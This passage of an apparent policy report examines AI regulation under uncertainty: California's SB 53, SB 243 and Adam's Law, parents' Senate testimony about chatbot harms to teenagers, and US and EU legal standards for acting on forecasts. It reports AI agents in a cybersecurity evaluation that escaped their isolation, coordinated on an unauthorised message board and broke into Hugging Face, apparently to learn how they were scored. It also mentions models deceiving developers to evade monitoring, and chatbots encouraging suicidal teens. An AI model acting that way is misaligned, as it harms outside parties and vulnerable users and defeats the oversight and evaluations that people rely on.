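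Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For some kinds of incidents, they required developers to report only those that cause harm.

As a result, a developer has to report the theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The third category covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, even if the only harm is property damage. The fourth is the only one that requires no actual harm, and it applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke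 it.

A narrow reporting duty can be sensible, since a small office could be overwhelmed by reports of trivial faults. But the theft of a frontier model is not trivial, and near misses are some of the best evidence available about unprecedented harms. Under a rule that required reports only after an injury, NASA's overseers would have received no reports of the space shuttles' damaged seals until *Challenger*'s crew had died.

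### What the parents told the Senate

On September 16, 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, three parents testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) records their sworn testimony. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after confiding in ChatGPT. The third parent, testifying as Jane Doe, said her autistic son became paranoid and began harming himself within months of downloading Character.AI. He was living in a treatment centre at the time of the hearing.

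The parents could support much of their testimony with written records. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam had. Garcia had only part of her son's conversations, because the company behind his chatbot claimed that his last messages were trade secrets. Forecasters of catastrophe have the same problem, since they also need evidence that AI companies hold.

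The transcripts show what the chatbots wrote, but not what would have happened without them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the senators that three in four American teenagers use AI companions. If so, about three-quarters of teenagers who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. Counting bereaved families whose children used chatbots would therefore prove little, just as counting children who showed signs of autism after a vaccination proved little.

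But unlike the case against the vaccine, the case against the chatbots doesn't depend on a count. A state can forbid a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal child without first showing that this raises the national suicide rate, because no responsible adult would do it. Torney's group had also tested Meta's chatbot by posing as 14-year-olds. Even when the testers clearly referred to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. Anyone can repeat a test like this without waiting for someone to get hurt.

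The parents asked for some of the same things as the people worried about catastrophe. Doe wanted companies to test AI products and outsiders to certify them before children could use them. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into one week to beat its competitors.

Senator Richard Durbin said that such stories made a distant issue feel personal to legislators. Two days later, the subcommittee's chairman demanded documents from five companies, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

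### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

Garcia had also testified at several hearings in favour of SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, without asking for the kind of empirical trajectory analysis he had previously requested. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* quotes him as citing "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people.

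*First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes a law that requires companies to keep sexual content away from minors, remind minors that they are talking to a machine and refer suicidal users to crisis services. Companies must also report each year on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, which could begin to supply the numbers that testimony lacks. Families can sue companies that break the law.

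Despite the parents' testimony, their allies did not get everything they wanted. Mealey's *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that could encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating. He feared it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

Testimony also did not produce a law much faster than forecasts did. Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* gives the same month for SB 243, so that bill was under way before Adam Raine's death that April. Both bills took about nine months to become law. Counting instead from February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047 and Sewell Setzer died, California took about 20 months to enact a law on each subject.

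The two subjects diverged in 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that legislators passed SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on September 10. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it.

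| | SB 53 | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophes | Self-harm and sexual content | The same, plus emotional dependence |
| Signed | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Risk assessments before release | As the company's own plan provides | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Can injured families sue under it? | No | Yes | Yes, for some violations |

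Adam's Law requires independent audits, which legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. Testimony about real children may have made this requirement easier to pass, but there are other explanations. A law about one kind of product threatens less of a company's business, and what an auditor should check is clearer. Someone can pose as a suicidal 14-year-old and see within minutes whether the chatbot offers help, while experts have no agreed test for whether a model might one day escape control.

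Some parts of Adam's Law have less support in the testimony. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots must by default limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Doe had told the senators that her family already used screen-time limits and parental controls. Her experience is a good reason to regulate what chatbots write to children, but it gives little reason to expect time limits to help much.

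As more states regulate chatbots, technology companies are also seeking wording in the laws that would exempt some of their key products, McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

Newsom's veto was part of a wider dispute about standards of evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This makes most sense for a ban or a licensing system, which may be hard to reverse and could deprive people of useful products if the danger is not real. The paper also called for studies of *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 applies this idea by excluding risks from information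 that is already public in much the same form.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. It underrepresents harms without a precedent and depends on what companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but find it harder to detect one that subtly associates the group with worse jobs.

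Researchers may also miss harms that are unfamiliar to them. Casper and colleagues cite work arguing that Western studies of fairness focus on race and gender and may overlook caste in India. A high standard of proof can therefore fail people already suffering from harms nobody has studied, as well as the possible victims of a catastrophe.

Their solution depends on distinguishing *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do (as a ban on a food ingredient does), from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it (as a requirement for nutrition labels does). They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will reduce the ignorance. They list 15 examples, including registering large models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the United States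 had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies, which their article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The two groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 17 researchers want a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends many of the same information-producing rules. The remaining dispute is mostly about which rules count as highly committal. SB 1047 contained both process rules, which required audits, and a substantive rule, which banned unreasonably risky releases. Critics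 who thought the evidence too weak for the ban could still have supported the audits.

Process rules have downsides too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring developers to register large models practically negligible. That seems right for a form but less so for a yearly audit. Information is also of limited use if the regulator has not decided which findings would lead it to demand more.

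### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention from people already harmed?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that such warnings distract from harms already happening. They named worker exploitation, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

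Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that headlines about catastrophe don't make the public care less about present harms. But critics can still object that these warnings give AI companies more influence over officials. If officials accept that the main danger is a future superintelligence, the people who seem best qualified to advise them work for the companies building it. Those companies may also find it easier to discuss a possible disaster than to compensate people their products have already hurt.

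SB 53 shows another way a focus on catastrophe can leave people out, because it counts only harm from a single incident. One attack that killed 51 people would qualify as a catastrophe under the law, but 1,000 suicides that chatbots contributed to in separate conversations would not. Similarly, its whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on critical safety incidents and who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so they would not protect an engineer who reported that a chatbot was harming children one at a time.

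Newsom, however, signed SB 53 and SB 243 within two weeks of each other, so attention to one harm evidently did not prevent a law on the other. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could support the same policies for different reasons. Testing before release is an example. If Raine is right that OpenAI rushed its safety tests, a rule that prevented this could protect a suicidal teenager this year and also make it harder for a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

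Whether one law serves both groups depends on its definitions. A law requiring reports of serious injuries and serious failures of control would cover both the Raine family's loss and the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone, while SB 53's reporting duty generally covers neither.

### How Europe, New York and Illinois differ

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a common rule for reported and predicted harms, because its definition of *systemic risk* includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

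In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it agree to report a death linked to a model within ten days and a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five. European officials should therefore hear about a stolen model before anyone gets hurt.

New York's RAISE Act had a history similar to that of California's law. ARI notes that the bill legislators passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law relies mainly on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical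 safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Illinois adopted this requirement without waiting for a catastrophe, so California's decision to audit chatbots for children but not frontier models may reflect bargaining in one legislature more than the persuasive power of testimony.

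### When part of a forecast comes true

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was putting them through a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation calculated their scores. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

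California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the state's attorney general had already told OpenAI of "serious concerns" about a separate issue, ChatGPT's effects on children and teenagers. If the new case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, earlier forecasts may be evidence of what the company knew, and a forecast too weak to justify a ban in 2024 could still help establish liability after the attack.

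It is less clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report an incident like this one. A break-in that injures nobody falls outside the categories that depend on death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers deceptive models but excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity evaluation is such a test.

In 2025, SB 53 listed cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes of a future catastrophe. Part of that forecast came true in the attack on Hugging Face. People who dealt with the attack can now testify about how they discovered it and what it took to stop it, but not about mass casualties, because there were none.

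A regulator can estimate how much this should change a forecast by breaking the forecast into steps. Suppose the forecaster's 2% came from a 20% chance that AI agents would escape their restrictions and attack outsiders, a 50% chance that they would then attack something that lives depend on, and a 20% chance that nobody would stop them in time:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

If the first step has now happened, its probability becomes 1 and the forecast rises to 10%. That increase is probably too large, because a break-in to a website by agents taking a hacking test is not strong evidence that agents would attack a hospital. Developers will also have tightened their restrictions since July. The regulator needs to know whether a safeguard limited the damage or the agents simply had no reason to do more, so an investigation like METR's is more useful than news of the attack alone.

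Chatbot harms that were once only predicted are now described in testimony. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) observes that a decade ago, the stories behind some of California's new laws seemed like fiction. Legislators could respond after the first deaths and still protect most children, but they would not have that chance with a catastrophe that did most of its damage at once.

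A proposed federal law would make it hard for the government to act on a predicted catastrophe. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

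Blocking a model is one of the strongest steps in AI policy, so a demanding standard is defensible. But "imminent" is a much stricter standard than SB 53's "foreseeable". The Hugging Face break-in might not have met it, since a judge would have wanted evidence that the next attack would be both catastrophic and soon. With weeks of warning, the government might have time to collect that evidence and go to court, but if hundreds of agents could organise an attack in an afternoon, it might not have proof until the attack had begun.

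## When does the law let a regulator act on predicted harm?

A court reviewing a safety rule starts with the statute that authorizes it, so a word like "imminent" or "foreseeable" can decide whether an agency may act on a forecast. American courts developed much of this law between 1976 and 1983, in cases about petrol, an industrial solvent and nuclear waste.

### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it made engines more efficient, and by the 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. Nobody disputed that large doses of lead are poisonous, but researchers couldn't tell how much harm came from exhaust fumes, because people also swallowed lead in food and some children ate flakes of old paint. Researchers also had no comparison group, because nearly everyone breathed the fumes.

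The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 EPA found "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and told refiners to cut lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises the first ruling. A panel of judges threw out the rule because they wanted facts showing that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant health hazard.

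In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed a three-judge panel by five votes to four and upheld EPA's limits on lead in gasoline. The companies argued that "endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. The majority replied that a hurricane can endanger a town and then leave it unscathed. It held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so EPA could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm". The agency could draw conclusions from theory and incomplete data if it explained them rationally, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

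The majority also wrote that the risk needed to justify a rule is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means that if a 10% chance of 100 deaths justifies a rule, so does a 0.01% chance of 100,000 deaths. The judges probably didn't intend such exact arithmetic, and they never said what level of risk would be enough.

Lead poisoning was a familiar disease, and the open question was how much exhaust contributed to it. The judges also relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), which involved something closer to an unprecedented harm. A mining company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns' drinking water. Breathing asbestos causes cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing it does. Another appeals court ruled that an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough to stop the dumping, though it gave the company a reasonable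 time to comply.

EPA's forecast about petrol held up well. Joseph Annest and colleagues found in 1983 that average blood lead in Americans had fallen by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. By then Congress had rewritten the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, the wording later at issue in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

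### One in a thousand

Benzene is a solvent that causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Workers who breathed far higher levels had developed leukaemia, but OSHA had little evidence about harm at 10 parts per million. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

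In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected OSHA's limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Four of them held that before setting such a limit, OSHA must find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2020). The fifth, Justice Rehnquist, thought that Congress had given the agency too little guidance.

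As a rough guide, the four justices said that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. A reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene significant. They left OSHA to judge risks between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection where reputable science supported it, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. An agency that is 60% sure that workers face a one in 500 chance of death would meet this standard, even though each worker would very probably survive.

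OSHA then made the calculation the justices wanted. In 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, estimating that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with ten at the new one. The estimated risk at the old limit was nearly 100 times the one the justices had given as an example of a significant risk. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

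The test has also led OSHA to decide against rules. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed-oil mills had some biological effect and unanimously recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to collect better evidence. But in 1985 officials found too little evidence that a lower exposure limit would reduce a significant risk.

The one-in-a-thousand figure measures the risk to each exposed worker, so it is a poor measure of a catastrophe. If there is a 2% chance that 100,000 of America's 340 million people will die within ten years, each person's risk is about one in 170,000. An agency that looked only at individual risk would rank this far below the benzene example, although it might be the country's worst disaster in decades.

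### A forecast that nothing would leak

In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never escape. No burial site existed yet, but the Commission expected to find one in a bed of salt and called the evidence for this "tentative but favorable". It acknowledged that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion could let water in. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the assumption prevented the boards from considering this uncertainty when licensing a plant.

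The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Court noted that the Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and had balanced it with a cautious assumption that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site closed. It added that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential".

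The justices deferred to a prediction that no harm would occur, so their deference does not favour precaution. They would probably have deferred to a well-explained prediction of leaks too.

The United States still has no permanent site for this waste. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw out a later rule because the Commission had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a permanent site. The court also said an agency could skip studying an accident's consequences only if the accident's probability was effectively zero.

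### What a court looks for in a forecast

Even a deferential court checks whether a rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, eighteen days after the nuclear waste decision. The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because it expected drivers to disconnect the belts. The justices rejected the repeal because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. They also said an agency cannot justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty".

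An agency relying on a forecast has to examine the relevant data, defend its main assumptions, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the evidence led to its choice. It also has to disclose important data and methods while people can still comment on them. It does not have to commission new research. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted the Federal Communications Commission's prediction about media ownership even though the data were sparse.

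Some statutes require "substantial evidence", a standard that courts have sometimes applied more strictly. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde, estimating that it could cause up to 51 cancers per million people. A federal appeals court overturned the ban the next year, in *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC*. The estimate depended on one experiment with rats, and most of the homes where officials had measured formaldehyde belonged to people who had complained, so those homes may not have been typical.

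### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. The Court also accepted that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". If an agency wanted to act on the forecaster's 2% estimate, a judge would now decide whether "endanger" covers a 2% chance of mass casualties, but the agency would still mostly decide whether the chance really is 2%.

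In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "will endanger", which a court could not do today. The result might well be the same, though, because the court also called that reading correct and Congress later wrote much the same idea into the Act. A very expensive rule faces another obstacle, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

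### Who can sue?

A company can almost always challenge a rule that regulates it, because complying costs money, but people who want protection from a future harm must show an injury of their own, as Massachusetts did with its coastline. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmentalists challenged a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two of them had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see the animals. The Supreme Court held that plans to go back "some day" did not show an injury that was "actual or imminent".

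*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) involved lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who expected the government to intercept their calls to people abroad. Five justices said the injury had to be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead.

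Some courts have let people sue over quite small risks. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a man challenge the sale of meat from cattle too sick to stand. He feared catching a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow" disease, which nobody had yet detected in an American cow. The judges reasoned that a severe harm can justify a lawsuit even if it is less likely. One week later, officials announced the country's first case of mad cow disease, and by the end of the month they had said they would ban meat from cattle that couldn't stand.

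In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The exemptions created a lifetime skin cancer risk of only about one in 200,000 per person, but the court inferred that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get cancer as a result. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), however, the Supreme Court refused to assume that forestry projects would harm at least one of an organisation's 700,000 members. It required the organisation to identify a specific member who would be harmed.

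Each American's risk from the forecaster's catastrophe is about one in 170,000, slightly higher than the risk in the ozone case. But in the ozone case, somebody in a large group was almost certain to get skin cancer, while the catastrophe has a 98% chance of harming nobody. A court that follows *Baur* might still let someone sue, but one that follows *Clapper* probably would not.

Companies alleging a false positive can therefore get into court more easily than people who fear a false negative. Even when those people can sue, judges review an agency's refusal to make a rule very deferentially.

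### From the worst case to credible evidence

The National Environmental Policy Act gives agencies another reason to consider catastrophes. It requires them to study the environmental effects of their major projects and permits, though not to choose the safest option. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, said that if an agency lacked important information, could not get it at a reasonable cost, and still wanted to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and say how probable it was. Under this rule, a court told the government to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil near Galveston, Texas.

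Critics said that the rule forced agencies to speculate. Environmental Law Reporter (1985) describes one of their examples, a ruling that officials had to consider whether even the slightest exposure to a herbicide might cause cancer, although they had found no credible evidence of danger at very low levels. The article found faults in the critics' case, but the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) agreed that the duty could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Its new rule required an agency with missing information to:

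1. disclose that the information was missing
2. explain why it mattered
3. summarise the credible scientific evidence
4. evaluate the likely effects with methods that scientists generally accept

The 1986 rule still required agencies to consider catastrophes with a low probability, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, was "not based on pure conjecture" and stayed within reason. The Council had earlier proposed a minimum probability for the dangers agencies had to consider, but it withdrew the idea after some commenters warned that this would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. The rule screened forecasts by the quality of their evidence instead of by their probability. This is a sensible way to exclude baseless forecasts, but it could also exclude a real danger that nobody had yet studied.

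The rule lasted until 2025. President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had required the Council on Environmental Quality to issue regulations, and the Council withdrew them all in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), saying it might no longer have authority to bind other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Council on Environmental Quality Rescinds NEPA Regulations*, the D.C. Circuit had already declared that the Council lacked this power. Some commenters predicted confusion, delays and weaker reviews, but the law firm Pillsbury reports that the Council called many of these harms speculative. The Council made the removal final without changes in January 2026.

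Agencies must still follow the Act and their own procedures, and a court could fault one for ignoring a well-supported forecast of disaster. But the Supreme Court said in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that judges owe these reviews "substantial deference". No government-wide regulation now requires agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

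European law takes a more general approach based on the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction against serious harm. The EU's treaties require environmental policy to follow the principle, and EU courts also apply it to health.

Farmers used to give animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the EU banned four of these drugs, including virginiamycin, because bacteria in animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to people. Segnana (2002) describes the evidence in *The Precautionary Principle*. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, relying on a laboratory report that stated there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use related drugs. The EU's scientific committee thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment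 on live rats, and the committee replied that it added nothing new.

Pfizer challenged the EU's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic additive, and lost in 2002. The judges held that officials need not prove that a danger is real or how serious it is, but cannot base a ban on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", resting on scientifically unverified conjecture. Officials also cannot aim for "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

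The judges separated scientific advice from the political decision about how much risk to accept. Officials first need the most thorough scientific assessment that time allows, from experts who are excellent, independent and open about their work. Elected governments can then reject the experts' conclusion, but Segnana explains that their reasons must be at least as scientific as the experts'. The Council of the EU met this test in Pfizer's case because it had used much of the committee's analysis, along with other research on resistance. The judges also took into account that resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread.

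Later research partly supported the ban. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that resistance to virginiamycin in one kind of bacterium from Danish chickens had fallen from 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000. This showed that farm use affected resistance in animals, but it did not show how many people the ban would save.

American and European courts have ruled that regulators can't act on conjecture, but they haven't defined precisely what conjecture is. In the cases where regulators won, they had evidence, and not just expert opinion, for at least one step between the substance and the predicted harm. It was already known that lead poisons people, that breathing asbestos causes cancer, and that bacteria in animals can become resistant to antibiotics.

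### One rule under both systems

Suppose a company sells a desktop machine that builds viruses from digital instructions. Nobody has misused one. In a survey of 30 experts, the median estimate is a 2% chance that someone will use one within ten years to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, but individual estimates range from 0.01% to 30%. Experiments show that the machine can build a harmless virus. Officials want to restrict sales to licensed laboratories under a law covering equipment that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

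| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must officials wait for an injury? | No, under this wording | No |
| Is there a minimum probability? | Not under this wording | No, but the risk can't be purely hypothetical |
| Who assesses the science? | The agency, which must answer significant comments | Independent experts, normally an official committee |
| Can officials reject scientific advice? | Yes, if they explain why | Yes, with reasons of similar scientific quality |
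| What if a milder rule might work? | They must explain why they rejected it | They must show that the ban is proportionate |

In the United States, the agency could rely on *Ethyl* for its reading of "endanger", though the company might argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a ban. The company could also challenge the survey. Officials would have to explain why they believed 2% and not 0.01%, and why making the machine refuse to give instructions for dangerous viruses wasn't enough. If they used the workplace safety law, they would need evidence of a significant risk to the people who operate the machine, and a forecast about the general public would not provide that.

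A European court would probably care more about where the science came from than about the exact percentage. A survey of volunteers might not count as independent advice. The experiment would help, but it shows only that the machine works. Officials would have a much stronger case if an independent laboratory had tested whether untrained people could use the machine to build something close to a dangerous virus.

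The company could challenge the ban in either system. If officials decided to do nothing, someone worried about an outbreak would find it much harder to sue. An American would have to persuade a judge that a risk of one in 170,000 was an injury. A European who went directly to the EU's courts would have to show that the decision affected them individually. In 2021 the EU's highest court turned away families who said the EU's climate targets were too weak, on the grounds that climate change affects everyone.

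## Which decision rules give weight to severe but uncertain harms?

Even when the law lets officials act on a forecast, they still have to decide whether they should. The simplest method is to compare what a rule costs with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a rule costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, and that the loss has a probability *p* of happening in any one year. The rule prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L* a year, so it is worth adopting when:

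*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

For a rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is:

$2 billion / (0.2 × $1 trillion) = 1% a year

American agencies have generally valued preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so $1 trillion is slightly less than the value they would put on 100,000 lives. The forecaster's 2% chance over ten years is about 0.2% a year, so the rule would prevent an average loss of about $400 million a year, far less than it costs. A committee that fully believed the forecaster could therefore reject this rule but adopt one that achieved the same for $300 million.

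### When the probability is only a range

Now suppose experts agree only that the yearly probability lies between 0.01% and 5%. The rule would prevent an average loss of $20 million a year at the low end, wasting nearly $2 billion, and $10 billion a year at the high end, far more than it costs.

If the regulator averages the low estimate of 0.01% and the high estimate of 5%, the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, which is high enough to justify the rule. The geometric mean, which analysts often use for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 0.2%, which is too low. The regulator can instead weight the estimates by how likely each is to be right. If these are the only two possibilities, the rule is worth its cost once the regulator gives the high estimate about a one in five chance.

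The fraction *r* can be just as uncertain. Electronic logs for truckers, for example, may not have prevented the crashes the regulator expected them to. If the $2 billion rule removed 2% of the risk instead of 20%, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.

### How much evidence is enough?

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. He thought people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

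Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists can avoid these judgments by reporting a probability and letting officials decide what to do. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that the judgments begin earlier, when scientists interpret their data. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. In her view, values can help scientists decide how much evidence to require, but can't replace evidence.

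So different rules can call for different strengths of evidence. Suppose a ban would cost $20 billion a year in lost products and remove 90% of the risk of the $1 trillion loss. A duty to disclose test results would cost $50 million a year and remove 1%. The ban is worth its cost if the yearly probability of the loss exceeds about 2.2%, and the disclosure duty is worth its cost if that probability exceeds 0.5%. A regulator that puts the probability at 1% should require disclosure but not impose the ban.

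A cheap rule doesn't always require less evidence, though. If nobody acted on the test results and disclosure removed only 0.1% of the risk, the disclosure rule's threshold would be 5%, higher than the ban's.

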